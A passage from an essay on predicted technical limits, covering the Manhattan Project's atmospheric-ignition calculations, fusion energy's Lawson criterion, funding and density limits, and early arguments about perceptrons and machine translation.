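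That second route used plutonium, an element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from uranium without sorting isotopes. Nobody had identified plutonium when Bohr made his judgement in 1939, so he could not have allowed for it. The Americans used plutonium in the Trinity test of July 1945, the first atomic explosion, and in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The project remained expensive because producing plutonium took reactors and chemical works on an industrial scale. Wiescher remarks in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* that the physics of fission was clear and that producing enough fuel was harder.

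In a separate talk, Wiescher puts the number of people involved at more than 125,000. The US government's Committee on Uranium started in 1939 with $6,000 for graphite, so spending rose more than 300,000-fold in about six years. Bohr reached Los Alamos at the end of 1943, and the physicist Edward Teller later recalled him saying that the Americans had turned the whole country into a factory, just as he had said they would have to.

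Bohr was right about the scale of the work, which no university or ordinary company could have done. But the phrase about one huge factory is an exaggeration. Two billion dollars was less than 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the war, and 125,000 people were about one in five hundred of its workers and soldiers. Bohr mistakenly treated a high cost as an impossibility. How much a government will spend depends on what it wants and fears, and he made his estimate seven months before the war in Europe began.

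His conclusion held much better in Germany. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the Germans had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, largely for logistical reasons. German and American physicists faced the same laws of nature and the same critical mass, but their governments had different amounts of money, industry and time. Anyone who claims there is a bottleneck therefore has to specify whom it holds back, as Lawford-Smith's example of the lone fruit-picker and the union shows.

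### Could a bomb ignite the air?

The fear of igniting the atmosphere dates from the summer of 1942, when Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with one of them, Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled that Teller asked one day what an atomic bomb would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. If the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy released heated the neighbouring air enough to fuse more, the fire might spread around the world.

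Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report that the two men met at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and decided they needed more experiments to rule out the danger. Meanwhile, Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Teller was soon convinced, by Bethe's account, and later asked the physicist Emil Konopinski to work on it in detail.

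Teller worried less about the sea than about the air. He explained in an interview for Web of Stories that seawater contains some heavy hydrogen nuclei that could react, but they are so sparse that the energy would disperse before a reaction could get going.

The fullest public version of the argument is a Los Alamos report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946. They imagined a region of very hot air and compared the energy it gains each second from fusion with the energy it loses. The burning can spread only if the gain is larger. They called the ratio of loss to gain the *safety factor*, so the fire goes out if the factor is above one.

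For each nitrogen nucleus, the gain is proportional to

n⟨σv⟩Q

where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume, σ the target area that one nucleus presents to another, v their relative speed, and Q the energy from one reaction. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds found at a given temperature. The main loss comes from electrons. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away.

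Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen, so they based it on the full geometrical size of the nuclei, as if two nuclei reacted every time they touched. In one version they kept that value at all energies, and in another they reduced it at low energies, where electrical repulsion keeps most nuclei apart. They set Q at 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and helium. The reaction that Bethe remembered from 1942, which makes carbon and oxygen, releases only about 10.5 MeV. They also assumed at first that all this energy stays where it is released.

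Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrinks as the air gets hotter, because faster nuclei overcome their repulsion more often. In a passage that Wiescher quotes, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called this "disquieting" and put the lowest safety factor at about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 MeV.

The value of σ behind the margin of 1.6 was close to the highest that anyone could defend. If the margin had come from best guesses, it would be alarming, since an error of a factor of two in σ would eliminate it. The temperature of 10 MeV is also far higher than a nuclear explosion produces in the atmosphere. It corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees, and according to Wiescher and Langanke an explosion heats the atmosphere to only a few million.

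The amount of air matters too. The fast helium nuclei from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, so a smaller ball of hot air would lose much of the energy that it needs to keep burning. Heating all the nuclei in a ball of that radius to 10 MeV takes more than 20,000 megatons, which is about a million times the energy of the Trinity explosion. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated that a fission bomb able to do this would have a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, or roughly 19,000 tonnes of uranium. Even then, they added, light crossing such a large fireball would collide with the electrons and take still more energy from them. (Physicists call this process Compton scattering, after the man whom Oppenheimer had gone to see.)

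Despite these numbers, their conclusion was guarded. They allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, according to the ending reproduced on historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog. They warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. They also thought the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable".

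### What the physicists knew before Trinity

The report is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the test whose safety it concerns. Wellerstein thinks the earlier reasoning was probably similar but can't confirm it, because he has seen only a reference to a 1943 report supposedly by Konopinski and Teller. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain the bomb would not ignite the air, and that his only worry at the test was that it might fail because of a part he had helped to design. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, says Konopinski had by then demonstrated that ignition could not happen. Enrico Fermi nevertheless took joking bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world, which at first displeased General Groves, the head of the project.

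At the Trinity test, James Conant, a chemist who helped to direct the American programme, saw the flash last far longer than he expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Three months later Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. On his blog, Wellerstein suggests discounting this claim a little, since Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb and had a reason to make it look safe by comparison.

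Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in high-pressure physics, raised a different objection in March 1946, before the first underwater test. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he found any argument for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe "exceedingly weak". He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it later learned that the case for safety was flimsy. Bridgman proposed no mechanism, so his letter is not evidence that the sea could burn, but his complaint about relying so heavily on an untested calculation was fair.

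In the 1950s, the young physicist Alexander Zucker made the missing measurements of how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, using a cyclotron at Oak Ridge that the Atomic Energy Commission had paid for. For security reasons, nobody told him directly why the government wanted to know. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion turned out to be less likely than the geometrical size of the nuclei implies, so the real safety factor is larger than the one in the 1946 report.

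The public heard a different number in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with Compton. She wrote that he had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth were more than about three in a million. According to Buck, the calculated chance was slightly less, so the work went on. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1975.

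Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote, in a letter that Inside Science quotes. The surviving report supports Bethe on the origin of the number, because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated a ratio of energies, not a probability. If the physics and the inputs are right, a safety factor of 1.6 means that no test will ignite the air, though the argument itself could still contain a mistake.

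Dudley's article did lead to new calculations. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory in California, concluded in *LLL comments on The Ultimate Catastrophe* that it is "completely impossible" for either the air or the sea to sustain fusion reactions. One calculation assumed a 375-megaton explosion from a bomb with a far higher yield for its weight than the laboratory thought possible. The reactions in the air stopped after producing less than 2.5 per cent as much energy as the explosion itself.

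### Twenty times more deuterium

In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (1979), the Livermore scientists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood worked out what conditions would let a nuclear detonation travel for any distance through a layer of fluid around a planet or star. They considered detonations in which the burning material is about as hot as the radiation passing through it, and others in which it is much hotter. They concluded that the Earth's air and oceans cannot carry such a detonation "under any circumstances".

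They meant the air and oceans as they are, because they also calculated how different the oceans would have to be to burn. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog's account of their figures, about one part in 6,000 of the hydrogen in seawater is deuterium, the heavy form that fuses most easily. An ocean with one part in 300, twenty times as much, could burn if an explosion of 20 million megatons set it off. That explosion would be about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, which released about 50 megatons. Weaver and Wood ruled out a self-sustaining reaction in the air's nitrogen altogether.

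The calculations of 1946 and 1979 support an in-principle limit much better than anything LeConte or Newcomb had. Together, the calculations cover every reaction in air or seawater that physicists had thought worth considering, and show by how much each one fails and what would have to change for it to succeed. Bohr had also named a condition, but the American government could meet it with money, whereas no government can increase the deuterium in the oceans twentyfold.

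The premises here are also safer. The arguments about chipmaking and flight failed because designers could change the apparatus, whereas these assumptions concern the composition of the air and the sea, which chemists have measured and bomb designers can't choose. The "less simple" way of burning that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller mentioned remains an open possibility, but nobody has since found one that works.

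The energy requirement is the less exotic of Weaver and Wood's two conditions. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck a shallow sea and released an estimated 120 million megatons, six times the energy they required. This was hardly a test of their calculation, because an impact spreads its energy through far more matter than a bomb does and heats it much less. But on their figures, a bomb of the same energy would not have ignited the sea either, because the sea had only the ordinary concentration of deuterium.

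## Fusion power: energy gain, the density limit and funding, 1955 to 2026

The physicists who feared that a bomb might ignite the air found that the reaction would die out. Generating electricity from fusion involves the same physics, but the reaction has to keep going. No law of nature forbids this. The Sun runs on fusion, and the United States exploded a fusion bomb in 1952. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over the first United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would learn to release fusion energy under control within twenty years, but by the end of 2026 nobody had built a fusion power plant.

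The Sun and fusion bombs show that fusion can release energy, but they don't show that a machine of affordable size can burn the fuel in a controlled way. The Sun holds its fuel together with the gravity of a whole star, and a fusion bomb needs an atomic bomb to ignite it.

An early forecast about laser fusion was also far too hopeful. Kim Budil, who directs the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, described it at the Council on Foreign Relations' public meeting *Science Fair Series* (2026). In the 1960s her predecessor John Nuckolls estimated that igniting fusion fuel would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy, but the laboratory eventually needed two million. Budil explained that Nuckolls had only a pencil and a one-dimensional simulation. Such a simulation can only show a fuel capsule shrinking evenly, but a real capsule can buckle or end up lopsided.

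### The Lawson criterion

The easiest fuel to burn is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen. At fusion temperatures it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. A deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus fuse into a helium nucleus and a neutron. The helium nucleus carries a fifth of the energy released and, because it is electrically charged, can stay in the plasma and heat it, while the neutron escapes with the rest.

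In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how well a machine has to hold its heat. The simplest version of his argument compares two rates, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had done for air. Each cubic metre of plasma heats itself at the rate n²⟨σv⟩E/4, where n is the number of fuel nuclei, ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily they react at a given temperature, and E is the energy of one helium nucleus. It loses heat at the rate 3nT/τ, where T is the temperature and τ is the *energy confinement time*, roughly how long the plasma would stay hot if nothing heated it. The two rates are equal when

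nτ = 12T / (⟨σv⟩E)

A plasma that does better than this ignites, meaning it can keep itself hot. Physicists often multiply both sides by T to get a single figure, the triple product nTτ. For ignition it has to reach about 3 × 10²¹ keV s m⁻³, according to *High-Gain High-Field Fusion Plasma*. (One keV, or kiloelectronvolt, corresponds to about 12 million degrees.) A plasma at 15 keV with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, about 250,000 times thinner than air, therefore has to hold its heat for two seconds. A laser machine squeezes its fuel to far more than the density of a solid, so less than a billionth of a second is enough.

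*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) stresses that density and time can make up for each other in this way, but temperature can't be traded for either. A magnetic compression experiment at Sandia National Laboratories reached a triple product above 10²¹, enough for a sufficiently hot tokamak to produce as much energy as was put in. The experiment was far from that point because its fuel was at only 2.6 keV.

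The Lawson criterion is an in-principle limit for a given fuel, since no engineer can change how readily nuclei react. Switching from deuterium-tritium to another fuel makes the criterion harder to meet. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the US Energy Research and Development Administration, estimated that every alternative needed at least ten times the nτ (density multiplied by confinement time) and five times the temperature.

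### Instabilities, materials and tritium

Lawson's formula gives the minimum τ a reactor needs, but not how to achieve it. The τ a machine achieves depends on how its plasma moves, which physicists repeatedly guessed wrong. In the 1950s, small bends in the plasma grew until it hit the wall. The *tokamak*, a doughnut-shaped vessel with strong magnetic fields, controlled the worst of these instabilities. Then, around 1980, experimenters found that the harder they heated a tokamak plasma, the worse it held its heat.

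Physicists also had some luck in 1982, when they discovered that a plasma with enough heating can suddenly switch to a calmer state, called high-confinement mode, and hold its energy much better. Most recent designs for tokamak power plants depend on this state. Lee (2026) reports in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* that a Swiss team has only now found a reliable way to predict how much heating the switch takes.

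Materials are a separate problem, because the escaping neutrons make the reactor walls radioactive and gradually damage them. In 1976 ERDA budgeted $500 million for a reactor to test materials and components, the most expensive of its supporting facilities. Nobody built it, and engineers still have no neutron source that can give a sample the dose it would receive in a power plant. This looks like a logistical bottleneck, but the tests could show that no material is good enough.

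Tritium is scarce because half of it decays every twelve years or so. The world's civilian stock is a few tens of kilograms, and a plant producing one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms a year. The plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when it absorbs neutrons, as Physics Today's *Harnessing energy from laser fusion* explains. Each reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so the plant can't waste many neutrons. Designers plan to add beryllium or lead, which give off two neutrons when a fast one strikes them. In calculations this leaves a small surplus of tritium, but no fusion reactor has yet run on tritium it bred itself.

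### The 1976 plan

People who blame the delay on money often cite the ERDA plan, because it tied the date of a demonstration reactor to the budget. Its planners described five programmes, which they called Logics. Costs are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 until the reactor starts.

| Programme | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | A fixed level of research | Possibly never | Not given |
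| Logic II | Moderate growth, with new projects waiting for funds | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Ample but limited | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Money a secondary concern | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Every reasonable request granted | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic II cost less per year than Logics III and IV but more in total, because the laboratories would have to run for longer. Only Logic V, which called for many more machines, had a higher total cost.

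Congress did not fully fund even the second programme. Between 1978 and 1998, the budget for magnetic fusion peaked in cash terms in the mid-1980s, at a little under $500 million a year, or about $300 million in 1978 dollars. For 1984, Logic II required $413 million and Logic III $648 million. By 1998, when the Logic III reactor was due to start, the budget was around $100 million in 1978 dollars, about a sixth of what Logic III required. Over the whole period the government spent less than a third of the $15.5 billion. The government's aim had also changed by the time of the plan from the Office of Energy Research (1985), which supported basic and applied research towards fusion as a "future energy option", given the energy situation of the time.

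The 1976 dates were never tested. In Lawford-Smith's terms, they were estimates of what would happen given a certain attempt, which the United States did not make. Nobody paid for the machines that were supposed to come before the demonstration reactor, and that is enough to explain why there wasn't one in 1998.

Full funding would not necessarily have produced a reactor. The planners treated physics results as a separate variable from funding. With Logic III funding but disappointing physics results, they moved the reactor's date from 1998 to 2005. If the results were poor, they gave no date and proposed to reassess in 1982. The planners were extrapolating a long way, because plasmas in 1976 had ion temperatures of 0.5 to 1.5 keV and a reactor needed about 10 keV. High-confinement mode was discovered six years later.

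The National Ignition Facility (NIF), Livermore's laser, is a better test of what funding can achieve. The government paid for it mainly to support nuclear weapons research. The laser was finished in 2009 and its managers planned to ignite fuel by 2012, but they didn't get more energy out of a target than the laser put in until December 2022. During those ten years, they had the machine but didn't understand why the capsules failed to compress properly.

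The reply is that physicists learn such things from experiments, and experiments cost money. High-confinement mode, for example, was discovered on a German tokamak that somebody had to fund. More machines would probably have led to earlier discoveries, and work on materials and tritium could have gone ahead in the meantime. This seems right, and it suggests that underfunding delayed fusion by years, perhaps decades. But nobody can say how long the delay was, because nobody knows when physicists would have made unexpected discoveries with more money.

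### The Greenwald density limit

Fusion power rises with the square of the density, so the designer of a tokamak wants a dense plasma. In 1988 the American physicist Martin Greenwald and his colleagues compared results from several machines and found a simple rule for how dense it could get:

n_G = I / (πa²)

Here I is the electric current in the plasma in millions of amperes, a is the radius of the plasma's cross-section in metres, and n_G is in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre. Above this density a tokamak plasma usually *disrupts*: it collapses suddenly and releases its energy into the walls. This can damage the machine, so operators have good reason to stay below the limit.

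Many people came to treat the rule as a ceiling, though nobody had derived it from a law of nature. Like LeConte's fifty-pound limit for birds, it summarised observed cases. It also leaves out heating power. *Increasing the density limit with ECRH-assisted Ohmic start-up on EAST* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites a rival formula that fits the records better. In that formula, the limit is proportional to heating power raised to the exponent 4/9, so doubling the heating would raise the limit by about 36 per cent.

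Several tokamaks had already exceeded the density limit. heise online's *China's EAST Fusion Reactor Reaches Plasma Density Above Previous Limit* mentions ASDEX Upgrade in Germany and DIII-D in California, which reached about 1.5 times the limit by firing pellets of fuel into the plasma. A machine in Wisconsin reached up to ten times the limit in 2024. The same year, *A high-density and high-confinement tokamak plasma regime for fusion energy* reported that DIII-D ran 20 per cent above the limit for 2.2 seconds while holding heat better than in standard high-confinement mode. This result matters for power plants despite the small margin, because designs for pilot plants call for densities of 1 to 1.3 times the limit together with good confinement.

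In January 2026 the team at EAST, a tokamak in Hefei in China, published densities of 1.3 to 1.65 times the limit. The machine normally runs at 0.8 to 1.0. They were testing a theory that puts the cause of the limit at the wall. Heating power that the plasma doesn't radiate away ends up on metal plates in the vessel and knocks atoms out of them. Some of those atoms enter the plasma and make it radiate more. The radiated power a moment later is therefore

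R₊ = α(P − R)

where P is the heating power, R is the power radiated now, and α is a number that grows with density. If α is below 1, the radiation settles to a steady level. If it is above 1, each swing is larger than the last and the plasma collapses. A cooler plasma next to the plates knocks out fewer atoms, which lowers α and leaves room for more density.

To cool that region, Liu and colleagues changed how they started the plasma. They let in more deuterium gas beforehand and heated the electrons with up to 600 kilowatts of microwaves during start-up. Both changes went with a cleaner plasma and a higher limit, but the evidence for the recipe is thinner than the headline figure. They list eight shots. Two of these used the same amount of gas and no microwaves, yet one reached 4.8 × 10¹⁹ particles per cubic metre and the other 5.5 × 10¹⁹. That gap is larger than any improvement they got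 from the microwaves. They put it down to the wall, which seems to have become cleaner from one shot to the next. (Using their round figures for current and radius, Greenwald's formula gives 3.9 × 10¹⁹. All eight shots beat that, though by 20 to 40 per cent.)

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *EAST Tokamak Experiments Exceed Plasma Density Limit* (2026) announced "stable operation" well beyond the usual limits. In the shot that Liu and colleagues describe in most detail, the density reached about 1.5 times the limit and then dropped rapidly to zero. EAST reached these densities, but it's less clear that it held them. heise online compares EAST's six-to-seven-second discharges favourably with DIII-D's 2.2 seconds, but the EAST plasma spent most of that time reaching the limit.

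The experiment used a current of 250,000 amperes, a quarter of what EAST can carry, and the density limit is lower at low current. Even the densest shot had only about half the density of the two-second example above. The team has not yet tried the method in high-confinement mode. The EAST experiment offers a possible explanation of the limit and a way to change it. The explanation will be much more useful if it also holds in a hot plasma with a large current.

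### Scientific gain, plant gain and price

Someone who says that fusion works may mean that the fuel released more energy than the machine delivered to it. The ratio of these two energies is the *scientific gain*, or target gain for a laser. NIF first exceeded a gain of 1 on 5 December 2022, when it reached 1.5. Its record is 4.13, from a shot on 7 April 2025 that produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, according to LLNL (2026), the laboratory's annual report. In April 2026 it was still the only facility to have exceeded 1, according to Livermore Vine's *LLNL advances on laser upgrade project intended to increase fusion yield* (2026). The operators have since lowered the laser's maximum energy as a precaution because of wear, but they plan an upgrade to 2.6 megajoules that could yield more than 30 megajoules.

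"Ignition" can mean that the fuel meets the Lawson criterion or that the target releases more energy than the laser delivers. Physics World's *National Ignition Facility's laser fusion milestone ignites debate* reports that a NIF shot in August 2021 met the Lawson criterion with a target gain of only 0.72. Most of the laser's energy never reaches the fuel, so the fuel can ignite even when the fusion energy released is less than the laser energy used.

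Judging by what they have published, private companies are further behind. Tokamak Energy's ST40 has reached 9.6 keV, which is nearly hot enough, but Wurzel and Hsu put its triple product at 6.3 × 10¹⁸, almost 500 times too small for ignition. General Fusion announced in October 2026 that it had passed 1 keV. Proctor (2026) reports in *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* that the company Fuse claimed a commercial record in August, with 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in one shot. The reactions that produce that many neutrons release less than four joules, and NIF's best shot released over two million times as much.

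*Plant gain* compares the electricity a power station produces with the electricity it uses. NIF's laser draws about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, according to the American Institute of Physics. Its record shot released less than 3 per cent of that energy, and released it as heat, not electricity. NIF's laser is old and was never meant to be efficient. Riccardo Betti, a laser-fusion physicist at the University of Rochester, says in Physics World's *National Ignition Facility's ignition milestone sparks fresh push for laser fusion* that modern lasers could reach 20 per cent efficiency, but that a power plant would still need a target gain of "at least 50–100". A rough calculation shows why. A laser with 20 per cent efficiency uses five units of electricity to make one unit of light. If the plant turns 40 per cent of its heat into electricity, a gain of 12.5 produces only enough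 electricity to run the laser, and at a gain of 50 the laser still uses a quarter of the output.

ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, is a similar case. Its designers aim for 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a scientific gain of 10. But running the machine may take another 300 megawatts of electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). ITER will not generate electricity, but even if it did, 500 megawatts of heat converted at 40 per cent efficiency would give only 200 megawatts of electricity, so it could meet its target and still have a plant gain below 1.

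The partners first planned to make plasma at ITER in 2018, then in 2025, and now plan to start deuterium fusion experiments in 2035. Workers have recently made better progress. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that they installed the seventh of the nine modules that form the vessel in November 2026. Lack of money doesn't explain most of this delay. Europe's share of the cost alone has risen to €25.8 billion, and the last of Europe's five vessel sections arrived sixteen years after manufacturing began.

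A plant with a good plant gain could still charge too much for its electricity. The company Inertia wants to build a 10-megajoule laser that fires ten times a second, whereas NIF fires about once a day. Inertia says in *How much fusion energy or gain do you need* that it needs a gain of 30 to supply 500 megawatts. Each shot would then give about 33 kilowatt-hours of electricity, including what the plant itself uses. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, that is worth less than two dollars, which has to cover the fuel capsule, the laser, the walls and the staff. No law of physics sets the price of a capsule, but a company that can't make capsules for well under a dollar won't be able to sell electricity at a profit at that price.

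On 2 December 2026 the European Commission published its first fusion strategy. By 2034 it wants to have in place the regulation, industry and finance that would let companies build the first fusion power plants. Feore (2026) notes in *Brussels bets on fusion power* that 2034 is not a target for generating electricity, though the Brussels Times' *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap* (2026) carried a headline about power plants by that year.

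## Computing: perceptrons, machine translation, search and quantum error correction

Physicists had to build expensive machines to learn how a fusion plasma behaves, but in computing a proof can sometimes settle what a machine can't do before anyone builds it. The proof covers only machines that meet its assumptions, though people often remember it as covering more.

### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

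The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a learning machine, in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. It learns by adjusting the weights after each mistake. Rosenblatt and his colleagues proved that this procedure finds suitable weights whenever they exist.

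Sometimes they don't exist. *Exclusive-or* is the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ would have to meet four conditions to compute it:

| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. By the first condition θ isn't negative, so 2θ ≥ θ and therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ. That contradicts the fourth condition, so no amount of training can find weights that satisfy all four.

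Olazaran (1991) shows in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that one extra unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. If both inputs have a weight of 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, either input alone switches the output on. The hidden unit responds only when both inputs are on, and subtracts 2 from the total, which keeps the output at 0.

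In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what a perceptron can compute. Their perceptron reads an image through a set of detectors, each connected to some of the image's points, and learns how much weight to give each detector. To tell whether the number of black points is odd or even, at least one detector must be connected to all the points. (Exclusive-or is the two-point case of this problem.) To tell whether a figure on a 100-by-100 grid is all in one piece, the machine needs detectors that each cover many hundreds of points. Detectors that large defeat the purpose of the design, which was to combine many small, local observations. These are in-principle limits, but only for machines with a single layer of adjustable weights.

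Minsky and Papert had no such theorem about machines with more layers. They saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over, and called for research to test "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". Neural-network researchers already knew that hidden units could compute functions like exclusive-or, but the methods known at the time for training those units were inadequate.

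In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that back-propagation, versions of which others had found earlier, could train many-layered networks. It replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. The program then works backwards from the error, calculates how much each weight contributed, and adjusts them all slightly. Minsky and Papert had allowed that someone might discover a "powerful convergence theorem" for many-layered machines. Back-propagation is not generally guaranteed to find good weights, but it usually does, and today's language models are many-layered networks trained this way. Minsky and Papert's theorems about a single layer still hold, but they were wrong to judge that extending the work to many layers would be sterile.

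Some of the book's critics thought the theorems were beside the point. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block remarked that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so a model of human perception needn't do so either. Bernard Widrow, an engineer who had built his own learning machines, told Olazaran that the proofs were "pretty much irrelevant" because his group was working with more complicated networks. Widrow's complaint about the theorems' scope was fair, but nobody in 1969 knew how to train the more complicated networks well.

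Many histories blame the book for ending funding for neural networks. Minsky encouraged this view in an interview published in 1981, saying there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969 and "our book put a stop to those". Papert later complained that people had taken the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad". His *One AI or Many?*, on Daily Papert, calls the standard history a "romantic story" with echoes of a fairytale, in which he has been given a part.

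Olazaran's interviews suggest that the funding problems came before the book. A group at the Stanford Research Institute lost its funding for neural networks in 1966, and Widrow had moved on to signal processing. Rosenblatt's main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, made grants of about $40,000 or $50,000, but he wanted far more for a large machine. Marvin Denicoff, who worked for that office, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to get the money well before the book came out. Another former official, Marshall Yovits, doubted that it would have helped, because the electronics of the time were not good enough.

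*Perceptrons* may still have contributed to the loss of funding. Many of its arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, and Minsky and Papert admitted that they wrote it partly because they thought money was being wasted on perceptrons. The book probably did more to keep funding away in the 1970s than to end it in the 1960s.

### The box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made a bolder claim about translation, without a theorem to support it. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) imagines a story in which a small boy looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Any competent reader knows that this is a playpen, not a writing pen, but according to Bar-Hillel "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work it out.

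Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation, believed that a word's meaning becomes clear from enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers, who also know how big things are. A toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. A program that relied on neighbouring words might link "pen" with "inkstand" and translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly, but it would then mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen".

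Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why the machine couldn't have this knowledge too. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". In a sense, people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, and fewer than nine, ten, eleven and so on. People infer these facts when needed rather than storing them all. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might conceivably make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them in the right circumstances.

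That concession undermines the word "imaginable". Bar-Hillel had good evidence that nobody in 1960 knew how to write such a program, which supports his more careful statement that high-quality automatic translation would not arrive "in the foreseeable future". But Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and wrote that the quality of automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for technical texts.

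Bar-Hillel's argument also assumed that somebody would have to put the encyclopedia into the machine. Developers of language models instead train a network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The changes that improve its predictions also make it reflect many facts about the world, so nobody has to write down that toy boxes are bigger than pens. The survey containing the pen argument, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), had a section criticising the "overestimation of statistics". Bar-Hillel was probably right about the statistics that a computer of 1960 could handle, but the obstacle turned out to be a shortage of text, computing power and good learning methods.

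Language models now interpret the sentence about the pen correctly, but this is weak evidence because textbooks have quoted that sentence for decades. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman et al., 2026) provides a broader test, in which a model chooses the right dictionary sense of a word in context. The best models are right about 95 per cent of the time. The task is easier than translation because the model gets a list of senses to choose from. On the hardest items, though, three professional lexicographers often disagreed, so some of the items that models get wrong may have no clear right answer.

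Machine translation systems still get some sentences like Bar-Hillel's wrong. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna et al., 2026) gives the example "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Leading systems translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses, although only men can hold a men's record. The benchmark consists of thousands of such examples from contributors around the world. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed about 40 per cent of the evaluation set. Contributors could submit only examples that at least eight out of ten systems had failed, so the score doesn't measure performance on ordinary translation.

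Zouhar and colleagues also gave the models the rule a checker would use for each example, for instance that the word for "nurse" must not imply a woman. The average pass rate rose from 7 to 90 per cent. Some of these rules practically give the answer away, so part of the improvement is unsurprising. But when the models wrote their own rules before translating, the pass rate reached only 13 per cent. In most cases, the models could translate correctly once shown the difficulty but could not find it themselves.

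Bar-Hillel's practical advice has therefore lasted better than his impossibility claim. He wanted human editors to correct machine output, since a service that claims human quality needs an editor as long as such sentences turn up occasionally. He also warned of an "80% fallacy", the expectation that once four-fifths of a job is done, the rest will take a quarter of the effort already spent. He expected the rest to take many times as much, and it did. He had no such support for his further claim that a few per cent would stay "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

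### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

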